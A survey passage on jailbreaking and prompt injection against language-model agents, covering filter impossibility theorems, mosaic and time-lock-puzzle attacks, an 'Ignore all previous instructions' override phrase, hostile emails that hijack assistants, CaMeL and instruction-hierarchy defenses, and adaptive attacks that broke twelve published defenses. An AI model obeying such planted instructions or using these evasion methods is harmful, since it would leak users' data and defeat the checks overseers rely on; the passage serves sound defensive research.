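Even a filter that judged every output perfectly could fail, because harmless outputs can be combined into something harmful. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Code that encrypts files also has legitimate uses, such as protecting a backup, and so do the program's other parts. A user who asks for each part in a separate conversation may get them all without the filter making a mistake. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each carry out an innocent step and together poison someone.

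The attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together. In an extreme case, the model supplies the letters of the alphabet and the user arranges them into a bomb recipe. The model has added nothing, because the user must already have known the recipe. How much a mosaic helps depends on how much of the difficulty lies in getting the pieces rather than assembling them. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) recommends measuring how far a model's answers help someone infer dangerous information, rather than whether each answer is dangerous. It also warns that a proper defense will make the model less useful to honest users.

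Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that can give only two different answers. If the answers stand for 0 and 1, a capable enough model could still reveal any text, one bit per conversation. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 conversations. At a limit of 100 conversations a day, one account would need more than five months, and a reviewer might well notice a user who requests only single bits.

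The paper also suggests defenses of this sort. It urges companies to treat harmful outputs as a security problem rather than one that a better classifier will solve, and it recommends access controls and user monitoring. It argues that computer security often faces "unsolvable" problems and still manages the risk.

### Newer theorems about filters

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the newest and most carefully qualified version of the undecidability argument. It proves that, for a model that can produce every finite text, a perfect filter, one that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all others, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless texts.

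A filter can make infinitely many errors and still make them rarely. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and blocks harmless ones as rarely as one likes. It allows only a long but finite list of harmless texts. The proof doesn't give a practical way to compile that list. Like the existence proofs that favor attackers, it doesn't show how hard it would be to find the thing it proves exists.

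Amer and colleagues also compare filters with monitors, which watch a program as it runs. A filter can't always tell from a program's text whether it will delete files. A monitor that sees every action can stop the program just before it deletes a file, without interfering with programs that never delete files. The monitor needs a list of harmful actions and the power to stop each of them. Monitoring works for an agent that operates software, but it doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, such as a weapon recipe.

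In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way of hiding a message so that nobody can read it without a set amount of computation. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. They prove that if such puzzles exist, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), "much faster" means that the filter runs for t^ε steps when the model runs for t, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a filter would have a million steps when the model has a trillion.

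The proof builds a model that looks for puzzles and obeys what it finds inside them. This shows that such a model exists, but not that any commercial chatbot is one. Ball and colleagues reply that a regulator who imposes a filter from outside needs one that works for every model. In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), they conceded that their model might behave in a contrived way, but pointed out that thieves stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had also once looked contrived. The example is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how likely this flaw is.

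Their experiments are more practical and less closely tied to the theorem. Llama Guard 2, a small filter from Meta, let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, and 88% when the team encoded the prompts with a simple letter cipher. For Google's ShieldGemma, the share rose from 79% to 92%. Undoing such a cipher takes almost no computation, so the results mostly show that these two small filters are weak.

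Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, including ones with more computing power than the model. They assume a measure of harm that neither the filter nor the model can compute, such as the long-term effects of a business plan, which are harder to recognise than a recipe for a known poison. Both results concern filters that have no access to the model's internals, so they don't apply to probes.

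*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives another proof, which concerns the model's parameters. The proof assumes very smooth functions. If two such functions agree exactly on a small region, they must agree everywhere in the connected region around it. No single setting of the parameters can therefore exactly match one response pattern on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs. This result depends mostly on requiring an exact match, since a smooth curve can come very close to two different lines on two separate stretches.

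### Impossible to eliminate and expensive to exploit

Two claims are easy to run together here:

- Elimination: no input gets the model to do what its developer forbids.
- Expense: every such input costs an attacker more to find and use than it is worth.

Where their assumptions hold, the impossibility theorems rule out eliminating jailbreaks or building a perfect filter. They do not establish how much effort an attacker needs to find a jailbreak. Every password-protected account has an input that opens it, but passwords are still useful because that input can be very hard to find. Trying every combination of twelve mixed-case letters and digits would take about 100,000 years at a billion guesses a second.

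Jailbreaks may take little effort. Wolf's three-sentence prompts took little, as did copied GCG strings. A complicated jailbreak can make a model less competent, but this effect seems to shrink as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6.

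None of these theorems can establish how much effort it takes to jailbreak a particular product, so companies have to measure it, as some later did by counting the hours testers needed to break a classifier. A failed search doesn't rule out a jailbreak, as *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) also points out, so the measured effort is only an upper limit, and a cleverer attacker may need less.

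Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software, so no algorithm can find every bug in every program or recognise every computer virus. Companies still patch bugs, and people still run antivirus software. The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so engineers have been able to prove particular programs correct, including the core of an operating system.

In one respect, the comparison makes language models look easier to secure than they are. A good software patch fixes a known bug for every input that would have triggered it, but blocking one GCG string doesn't fix the weakness for other inputs. A proof of correctness needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmful reply. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Amer and colleagues cite, similarly distinguishes prompt injection from some older injection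 attacks, in which the machine itself can enforce the boundary between instructions and data.

Amer and colleagues also give a lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses a model. It is the share of uses that come from attackers, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the least damage a successful attack would do. Account checks can reduce the share of attackers, and classifiers can reduce the chance of success. For insults or petty fraud, ordinary safeguards may bring this bound low enough. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the damage is so large that a one-in-a-thousand chance of success may still be too high.

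## Prompt injection: train the model or restrict its permissions

Amer and colleagues' formula for expected loss includes both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it then does. To defend against prompt injection, some researchers train the model to ignore text that attackers have planted, so that fewer attacks succeed. Others assume that some attacks will still succeed, and limit the damage by restricting what the model can do.

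### A name borrowed from databases

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of text that made OpenAI's GPT-3 drop a translation task and print a taunt instead. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the trick after SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites.

SQL is a language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by taking whatever name a visitor types and pasting it into an SQL command. A visitor can type a "name" that ends the command early and adds another one, such as one that deletes the customer table, and the database runs both. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which give the database the command and the name separately. The database then treats the name as a name, even if it looks like a command.

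Willison hoped that OpenAI would offer something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. Goodside tried putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, but someone soon found a way around the quotation marks. Other people suggested asking the model to check for injections, but an attacker could plant an instruction for the checker to report nothing.

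Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea" how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought the two-slot solution, which separates instructions from data, was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models.

### A hostile email

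In these early examples, the attackers typed their text directly into the program. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023. In this version, a third party leaves the text where the model will find it.

Suppose a user tells an email assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker wrote that email and included an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The assistant's software fetches the email and adds it to the text containing the user's request. The model then predicts what comes next from all the text. If it predicts a command to forward the documents, the software carries it out, because the user has allowed the assistant to send mail. The attacker doesn't need the user's password or a bug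 in the mail program.

### Why the database fix doesn't carry over

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by NCSC technical director David C, called the comparison dangerous. A database engine can enforce the boundary between commands and data, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. A label marking text as data is just more tokens, which the model might not follow.

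David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit the model's actions with ordinary software and to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may not be a good use for a language model.

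The comparison with SQL also fails because users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in the data. A database never has to run commands contained in a customer's name, but one of the test tasks that Ma and colleagues use tells the assistant to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Even a model that could perfectly separate the user's words from the web page would still have to decide which of the page's instructions to follow.

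In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) compare prompt injection to memory corruption attacks. In older programming languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the space set aside for some data and overwrite its own internal values, which attackers exploit to take control of the program. Decades of research on protecting C programs had little success. The lasting solutions were to prove a program correct or to switch to a language such as Rust, which rules out most of these errors. The team, which includes the AI safety researcher Yoshua Bengio, concludes that a defender can't win an arms race without a clear boundary between code and data, and should build a different environment instead.

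They also criticise developers for adding safety after a model has learned everything else. They compare this to the internet's routing system, whose designers did not build in security and whose users have struggled to add it since. This history supports their diagnosis better than their remedy, because nobody has yet built a language model whose design prevents prompt injection the way Rust's design prevents most memory errors.

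### Ranking instructions by their source

Williams-King and colleagues report that the simple phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. OpenAI then began using a defense called "instruction hierarchy", which Wallace and colleagues at the company had described that April.

The hierarchy ranks text by source, with the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text fetched by a tool last. Training on examples where lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction. In the email example, the user asked for a reminder, so the model should ignore the email's request for tax documents. But the model still reads both requests in one stream of text, and following the ranking is a learned habit that can fail. Williams-King and colleagues note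 that later attacks exploited the same confusion.

Other researchers have since trained models to ignore any instructions in the fetched data. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes extra training of this kind for a small model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama from Meta. On a set of easy tasks, successful injections fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, while the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 25% to 32%. A further round of training cut successful injections to zero but lowered task completion to 28%.

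OpenAI now trains its agents against attacks generated by another model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the agent in Atlas, a web browser the company launched in October 2025. The attacking model generates an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would reason and act. The attacking model then revises and retests the injection several times. OpenAI trains the browser agent to resist the attacks that worked. The company expects its own attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do, because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning.

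One of these attacks used an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email during the task and sent the letter. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen Atlas, and by late December 2025 it had given all users a newly trained agent.

The strongest evidence for training comes from recent models with no other protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports 949 injection tests on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't separate the effect of training against injections from other differences between the models. For example, the attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Gemini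 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model also completed just 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to do what the attackers wanted.

GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, but its true failure rate on attacks like these could still be as high as about 0.4%, or four in every thousand hostile emails. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating the score as a measure of general robustness, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition in 2026 had some success against every frontier model tested.

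### Tracing the email through CaMeL

David C recommends a rule that Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, came up with. When a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could do only what the user would let that stranger do. This would protect the tax documents, but it would also stop the assistant from sending Bob his reminder.

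Willison had proposed a less drastic design with two models in April 2023. A privileged model talks to the user and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads any untrusted text, which the privileged model never sees. This prevents untrusted text from changing the plan, but the quarantined model still supplies details such as Bob's address, and a hostile email can make it supply the attacker's address instead.

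CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a check on those details. Carlini was one of the authors. Its name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and capabilities here are tags attached to each piece of data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with the same request for a reminder to Bob. With the hostile email added, it works like this:

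1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to fetch the latest email, find Bob's address in it and send a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than an AI model, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The line about tax documents may fool this model completely, but the program has no step that sends tax documents, and the email can't add one.
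4. The attacker may have got the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob. The interpreter has kept track of where the address came from, so the address is tagged as untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a small function that looks at the proposed action and the tags on its data, then allows or denies the action. If the policy allows mail only to trusted addresses, the interpreter can stop and ask the user to approve this one.

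The tax documents are safe however persuasive the email is, because the planner never reads it. Protection against the false address is weaker, since it depends on someone writing a sensible policy and the user noticing that the address is wrong. The CaMeL paper warns that people who have to approve every action get tired and start saying yes to everything. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

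### Results on AgentDojo

The CaMeL paper tested its defense on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by some of the same researchers. AgentDojo simulates office software, Slack, a bank and a travel service. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 attacker goals, which gives 949 attack tests. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared defenses on AgentDojo using GPT-4o.

| Setup | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
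|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The CaMeL row comes from the CaMeL paper's own results, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce. Their own defense, the Sanitizer, is a language model that removes suspicious text from whatever the tools return. It does better in the table, blocking every attack and completing more tasks, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues also argue that the benchmark's attacks are weak, and an attacker may be able to fool the Sanitizer like any other model. Ma and colleagues saw this happen to PIGuard, a classifier that blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% succeed once a program rewrote the attacks using feedback. CaMeL, by contrast, doesn't have to recognise an injection to keep it out of the plan.

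Without an attack, CaMeL lowered task completion by 29 percentage points. Suppose one task in a thousand involves a hostile message. Over a million tasks, CaMeL would leave about 294,000 more unfinished and prevent about 577 hijackings, or roughly 500 unfinished tasks for each hijacking prevented. That is a very bad trade-off for an assistant that summarises newsletters, but it may be a good one for an assistant that can empty a bank account. If the model already resists most attacks, CaMeL prevents fewer hijackings, so more tasks go unfinished for each one prevented unless CaMeL's effect on task completion also shrinks.

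### What a fixed plan can't do

CaMeL hinders stronger models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together. It lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, which used mostly smaller models, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defenses and reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

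Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the email says the meeting has moved, an ordinary assistant can check the calendar before writing to Bob, but a CaMeL assistant can do this only if its program already includes a step for that case. Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner can't look at an example while it works.

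The guarantee can also break when several agents work together. Peters-Gill's team, which includes Ilia Shumailov, another of CaMeL's authors, built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the applicants' details, along with an instruction that an attacker had planted. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it obeyed the planted instruction and also emailed the details to an outsider.

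The team fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately, much as a parameterized query does. The fix blocked every attack in their tests but reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points. They acknowledge that the interpreter can still fail to track some untrusted data, so the software may not always meet the design's guarantees.

Agents that use a screen are even harder to protect this way. They normally look at the screen before every click, but the planner must not see untrusted content. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a long program with branches for whatever might appear. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

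An attacker could also exploit the program's branches. If the program has a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can get the agent to click it and visit a malicious website. The attack misleads the agent about which step applies, without adding any steps to the program. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defense that checks the agent's web requests and tool calls, but lists recovery from unexpected screens as an open problem.

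### What developers promise in 2026

Hardly anyone on either side claims to have solved prompt injection. The CaMeL paper says that it remains unsolved. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said that firm guarantees were difficult and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. The browser company Brave had already warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable (Fortune, 2025).

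They disagree more about what to do in the meantime. The NCSC's advice would keep language models out of some jobs altogether. OpenAI released an agent in its Atlas browser that can read a user's email and click on anything in the browser, and it keeps improving the defenses while people use it. OpenAI also restricts the agent's permissions, though much more loosely than CaMeL does. According to Fortune, OpenAI's security chief described two such restrictions when Atlas launched: a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode that keeps the user involved on sensitive sites. Atlas also asks for confirmation before some actions, such as buying something or sending an email. These restrictions depend on users choosing the safer mode and reading what they approve.

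Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination, in one agent, of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't leak private data to a stranger in this way, but an email assistant needs all three to do its job. Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that CaMeL, a tool for developers, doesn't help people who use an agent that someone else built.

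OpenAI advises those people to give the agent specific tasks and to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." Measurements by Ma and colleagues support this advice. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defense, a fixed attack succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount or a recipient, and 87.5% when the user let the fetched text determine the task. Two of the defenses that restrict permissions did much better on those open-ended requests, but partly because they often limited the agent to reading. This limit protects against most injections, but an agent that can only read a to-do list can't carry out the tasks on it.

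## Twelve published defenses broken in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One was PIGuard, the classifier that Ma and colleagues later got past in an easier test, using rewritten attacks. The team of fourteen included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Nasr and Carlini had both worked on the GCG attack two years earlier. The paper appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026.

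### Fixed lists and small budgets

Nasr and colleagues complain that few people who publish a defense try hard to break it. Many test it on a fixed list of jailbreaks or injections that worked against some older model. Others run a general-purpose attack program such as GCG with little compute, without adapting it to the defense. They call such testing "strictly worse" than in research on image classifiers a decade earlier. The comparison is harsh, since Carlini himself counts thousands of papers that got image defenses wrong. Their examples of weak testing include work by Meta and xAI as well as by academic researchers.

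A fixed list of attacks tests only whether a defense recognises those attacks. In an extreme example, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that blocks text a language model finds improbable, such as the gibberish in a GCG suffix. The filter blocked all 100 harmful requests that carried this kind of suffix, but none when a program surrounded the same requests with fluent English sentences instead.

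Skilled people are still better than programs at attacking chatbots, as Rando and colleagues had also pointed out. Nasr and colleagues therefore think testing a chatbot defense is more like ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks for one particular target, than like image research.

### Attacks by program and by contest

The team considered three levels of access. With full access, the attacker sees the model's parameters and can compute gradients. With partial access, the attacker can only send queries, but sees the probability the model assigned to each possible output. With the least access, which ordinary users have, the attacker sees only the finished text. At every level, the attacker has plenty of computing power and knows how the defense works.

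The team used four kinds of attack, all of which repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch.

The gradient attack was GCG. The team used it on only one defense and considers such methods unreliable for text.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training writes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for a total of five attempts. The team ran 32 of these sessions for each example, then trained the model to make the more successful kinds of attempt more often.

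In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising earlier attempts, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. The attack repeats these steps for up to 800 queries without changing the attacking model.

For the human attack, the team held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an AgentDojo agent would come across during an office task, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. Shorter attacks earned more points. Participants beat every challenge without knowing which defense, if any, they faced.

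On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded on each one, while the program succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the people because hundreds of them could try, while the program had one run at each scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

Most submissions failed. Between 1.1% and 2.4% of submissions worked against GPT-5 protected by a defense called MELON. Even at a 1.1% success rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 67% chance of at least one success.

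### Defenses built from prompts, filters and secrets

Seven of the twelve defenses fit around an existing model, so the team could test them on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In the table, the "fixed attack" is a template that comes with AgentDojo. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded on GPT-5 Mini |
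|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses and that the search raised the success rate above 95%. The 1% figure for Spotlighting comes from a model already trained to resist prompt injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack. Sandwiching failed because the attacks presented the malicious action as a step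 the user's task required.

A third prompting defense, RPO, uses an optimiser to find a prompt meant to prevent jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are prompt-injection detectors. The search program received each detector's confidence score and used it to measure how close an attack was to evading detection. PIGuard resisted best, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if tuned to raise fewer false alarms. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

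Two more defenses rely on a secret. The first, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The original paper reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement learning attack found texts that passed this check and still switched the model to a different task. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

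MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent tries the same action again, the untrusted text probably caused it. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. With that information, it succeeded 95% of the time, by finding texts that caused the harmful action only in the first run.

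The last three defenses, StruQ, MetaSecAlign and circuit breakers, retrain the model itself. StruQ failed in every case the team tried, although the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained against injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. Most successful attacks on this kind of defense imitated instructions from the system, which the model ranks above ordinary data.

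### Two years of attacks on circuit breakers

Andy Zou, first author of the GCG paper, and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. Unlike refusal training, this method uses training to redirect the internal activity associated with harmful text, so that the model can't continue a harmful answer even if a jailbreak gets it to start one. If this worked for all harmful text, the wording of the attack wouldn't matter.

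In the original tests, single-message attacks of kinds the model had not seen in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average, according to *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025).

As early as July 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* reported that outside testers were getting past the defense by hand, in one case just by changing the spacing of the text, and warned that the original assessment "may be overestimated". Zou's team had made the work easy to check by releasing its code and models and helping with the evaluation. Thompson and Sklar's 2024 post *Breaking circuit breakers* is cited in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a paper from August of that year whose title criticizes LLM defenses more broadly.

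Circuit breakers still did well in other tests that year. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model that generates GCG-style suffixes in bulk. This generator had learned from a Llama 2 model without circuit breakers. Against a copy with them, it succeeded on none of 100 requests in one test set, with 200 attempts allowed for each, and on 10 of 520 in another. Its developers suspected that the few successes produced internal activity unlike anything in the circuit breakers' training data.

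The 2025 study of multi-turn jailbreaks then automated an attack that works toward the forbidden answer over several turns. It ran 20 conversations for each of ten harmful goals against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of them, only slightly less often than against the original model. In October, the reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried.

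The tests behind these success rates of about 2%, 54% and 100% used different models and requests, but they differed most in the attacker. The suffix generator had been prepared for an undefended model, while Nasr's attacker trained directly against the circuit breakers. The rates therefore don't show that the defense weakened over time.

### What the success rates leave out

Nasr and colleagues say they didn't aim to measure how hard each defense is to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. A company might still want a defense that forces every attacker to run a cluster for a day, and developers measure that kind of protection when they count the hours testers need to break a defense.

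The attacks seem to have needed few queries, judging by some of the paper's own numbers. When the search succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 queries to find the first working attack. Spotlighting raised this to 14, MELON to 20 and PIGuard to 46. The highest median was 110, for MELON around GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search failed. Even so, the large budget that critics might object to made little difference for most of the defenses in the table.

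The feedback is harder to defend as realistic. The program received the agent's response to each attempt and, when a detector was in place, the detector's confidence that the attempt was an injection. Someone who hides an injection in a web page usually can't watch a stranger's assistant read it. They could buy the same assistant and practise on it, but a company's private filter wouldn't normally reveal a confidence score.

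The results on GPT-5 Mini also complicate the claim that the defenses were broken. The fixed attack never worked on this model, with or without a defense, so that test couldn't have shown whether any defense helped. The search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would bring this close to the other models' rates, but they didn't test this. Spotlighting cut successful attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although they write that the prompting defenses add no robustness. The drop is too large to be explained by the choice of 80 scenarios, although the search varies a lot from run to run.

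The team left out CaMeL and similar defenses because these fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the attack would certainly fail in most of the scenarios. Five members of the team had also helped write the CaMeL paper. Their reason is sound, but the omission means that all twelve broken defenses depend on a model or detector to resist or recognise an attack, so the results provide little evidence about defenses that restrict what an agent may do.

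*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes to test those defenses just as hard. Its attacker knows the policy and tries to fake the labels that record where data came from and to persuade the user to approve a harmful action. The paper reports a first run of this test, but as of June 2026 it treated the outcome of a strong attack as unknown.

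### Several layers at once

Commercial systems combine several safeguards, but Nasr and colleagues tested each defense separately. They write that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem, but they give no success rates for such a stack. In their closest tests, they put detectors around MetaSecAlign instead of ordinary Llama 3.3, which made two layers of defense.

With Model Armor, the fixed attack succeeded 33% of the time against ordinary Llama and 4% against MetaSecAlign, so the trained model seemed to add a lot of protection. The search attack succeeded 82% of the time against both. With PIGuard, it succeeded slightly more often against MetaSecAlign (64%) than against ordinary Llama (61%). The trained model noticeably reduced the search attack's success rate only with MELON, from 95% to 84%.

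People who build defenses still have a reasonable argument for layering them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that Zhan and colleagues had already broken eight injection defenses in 2025, each more than half the time, and concludes that improving a single detector brings diminishing returns. It recommends combining detectors that look for unrelated signs of an attack, so that an attacker has to get past all of them with the same text.

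How much this helps depends on whether the detectors miss the same texts. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two independent layers that each miss 10% together miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%. The formula assumes that the same texts go to both layers, and it can't predict what happens when an attacker designs new texts for the whole system.

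Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked a whole system. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, the chatbot from the 2023 attack papers. Their attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards and 2% of the time with all seven. This gives only limited support for layers, because one safeguard, a guard model that classifies both requests and replies, held the attack to 3% by itself. The other six together still let it succeed 57% of the time, more than the 47% expected from testing each one separately.

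The additional layers also blocked many harmless requests. Adding the guard model alone made the system refuse 26% of one harmless set, and the full system refused 83%. In a second set of 400 harmless requests, the full system answered only two. A company would tune its safeguards better, and Vicuna is a small model from 2023. The guard model's good result also depended on the attack used, since a different attack with one-thirtieth of the search budget got past it 19% of the time.

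*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that an attacker can plan for layers. Working at FAR.AI with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, the researchers built their own system of stacked filters. Conventional attacks never succeeded on its catastrophic-risk scenarios, but their method, STACK, which breaks the layers one after another, succeeded 71% of the time. Because they built the system themselves, the 71% isn't an estimate for any company's product. But the result shows that a 0% success rate for attacks designed for single models is poor evidence that a layered system is secure.

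### Defenses and attackers in 2026

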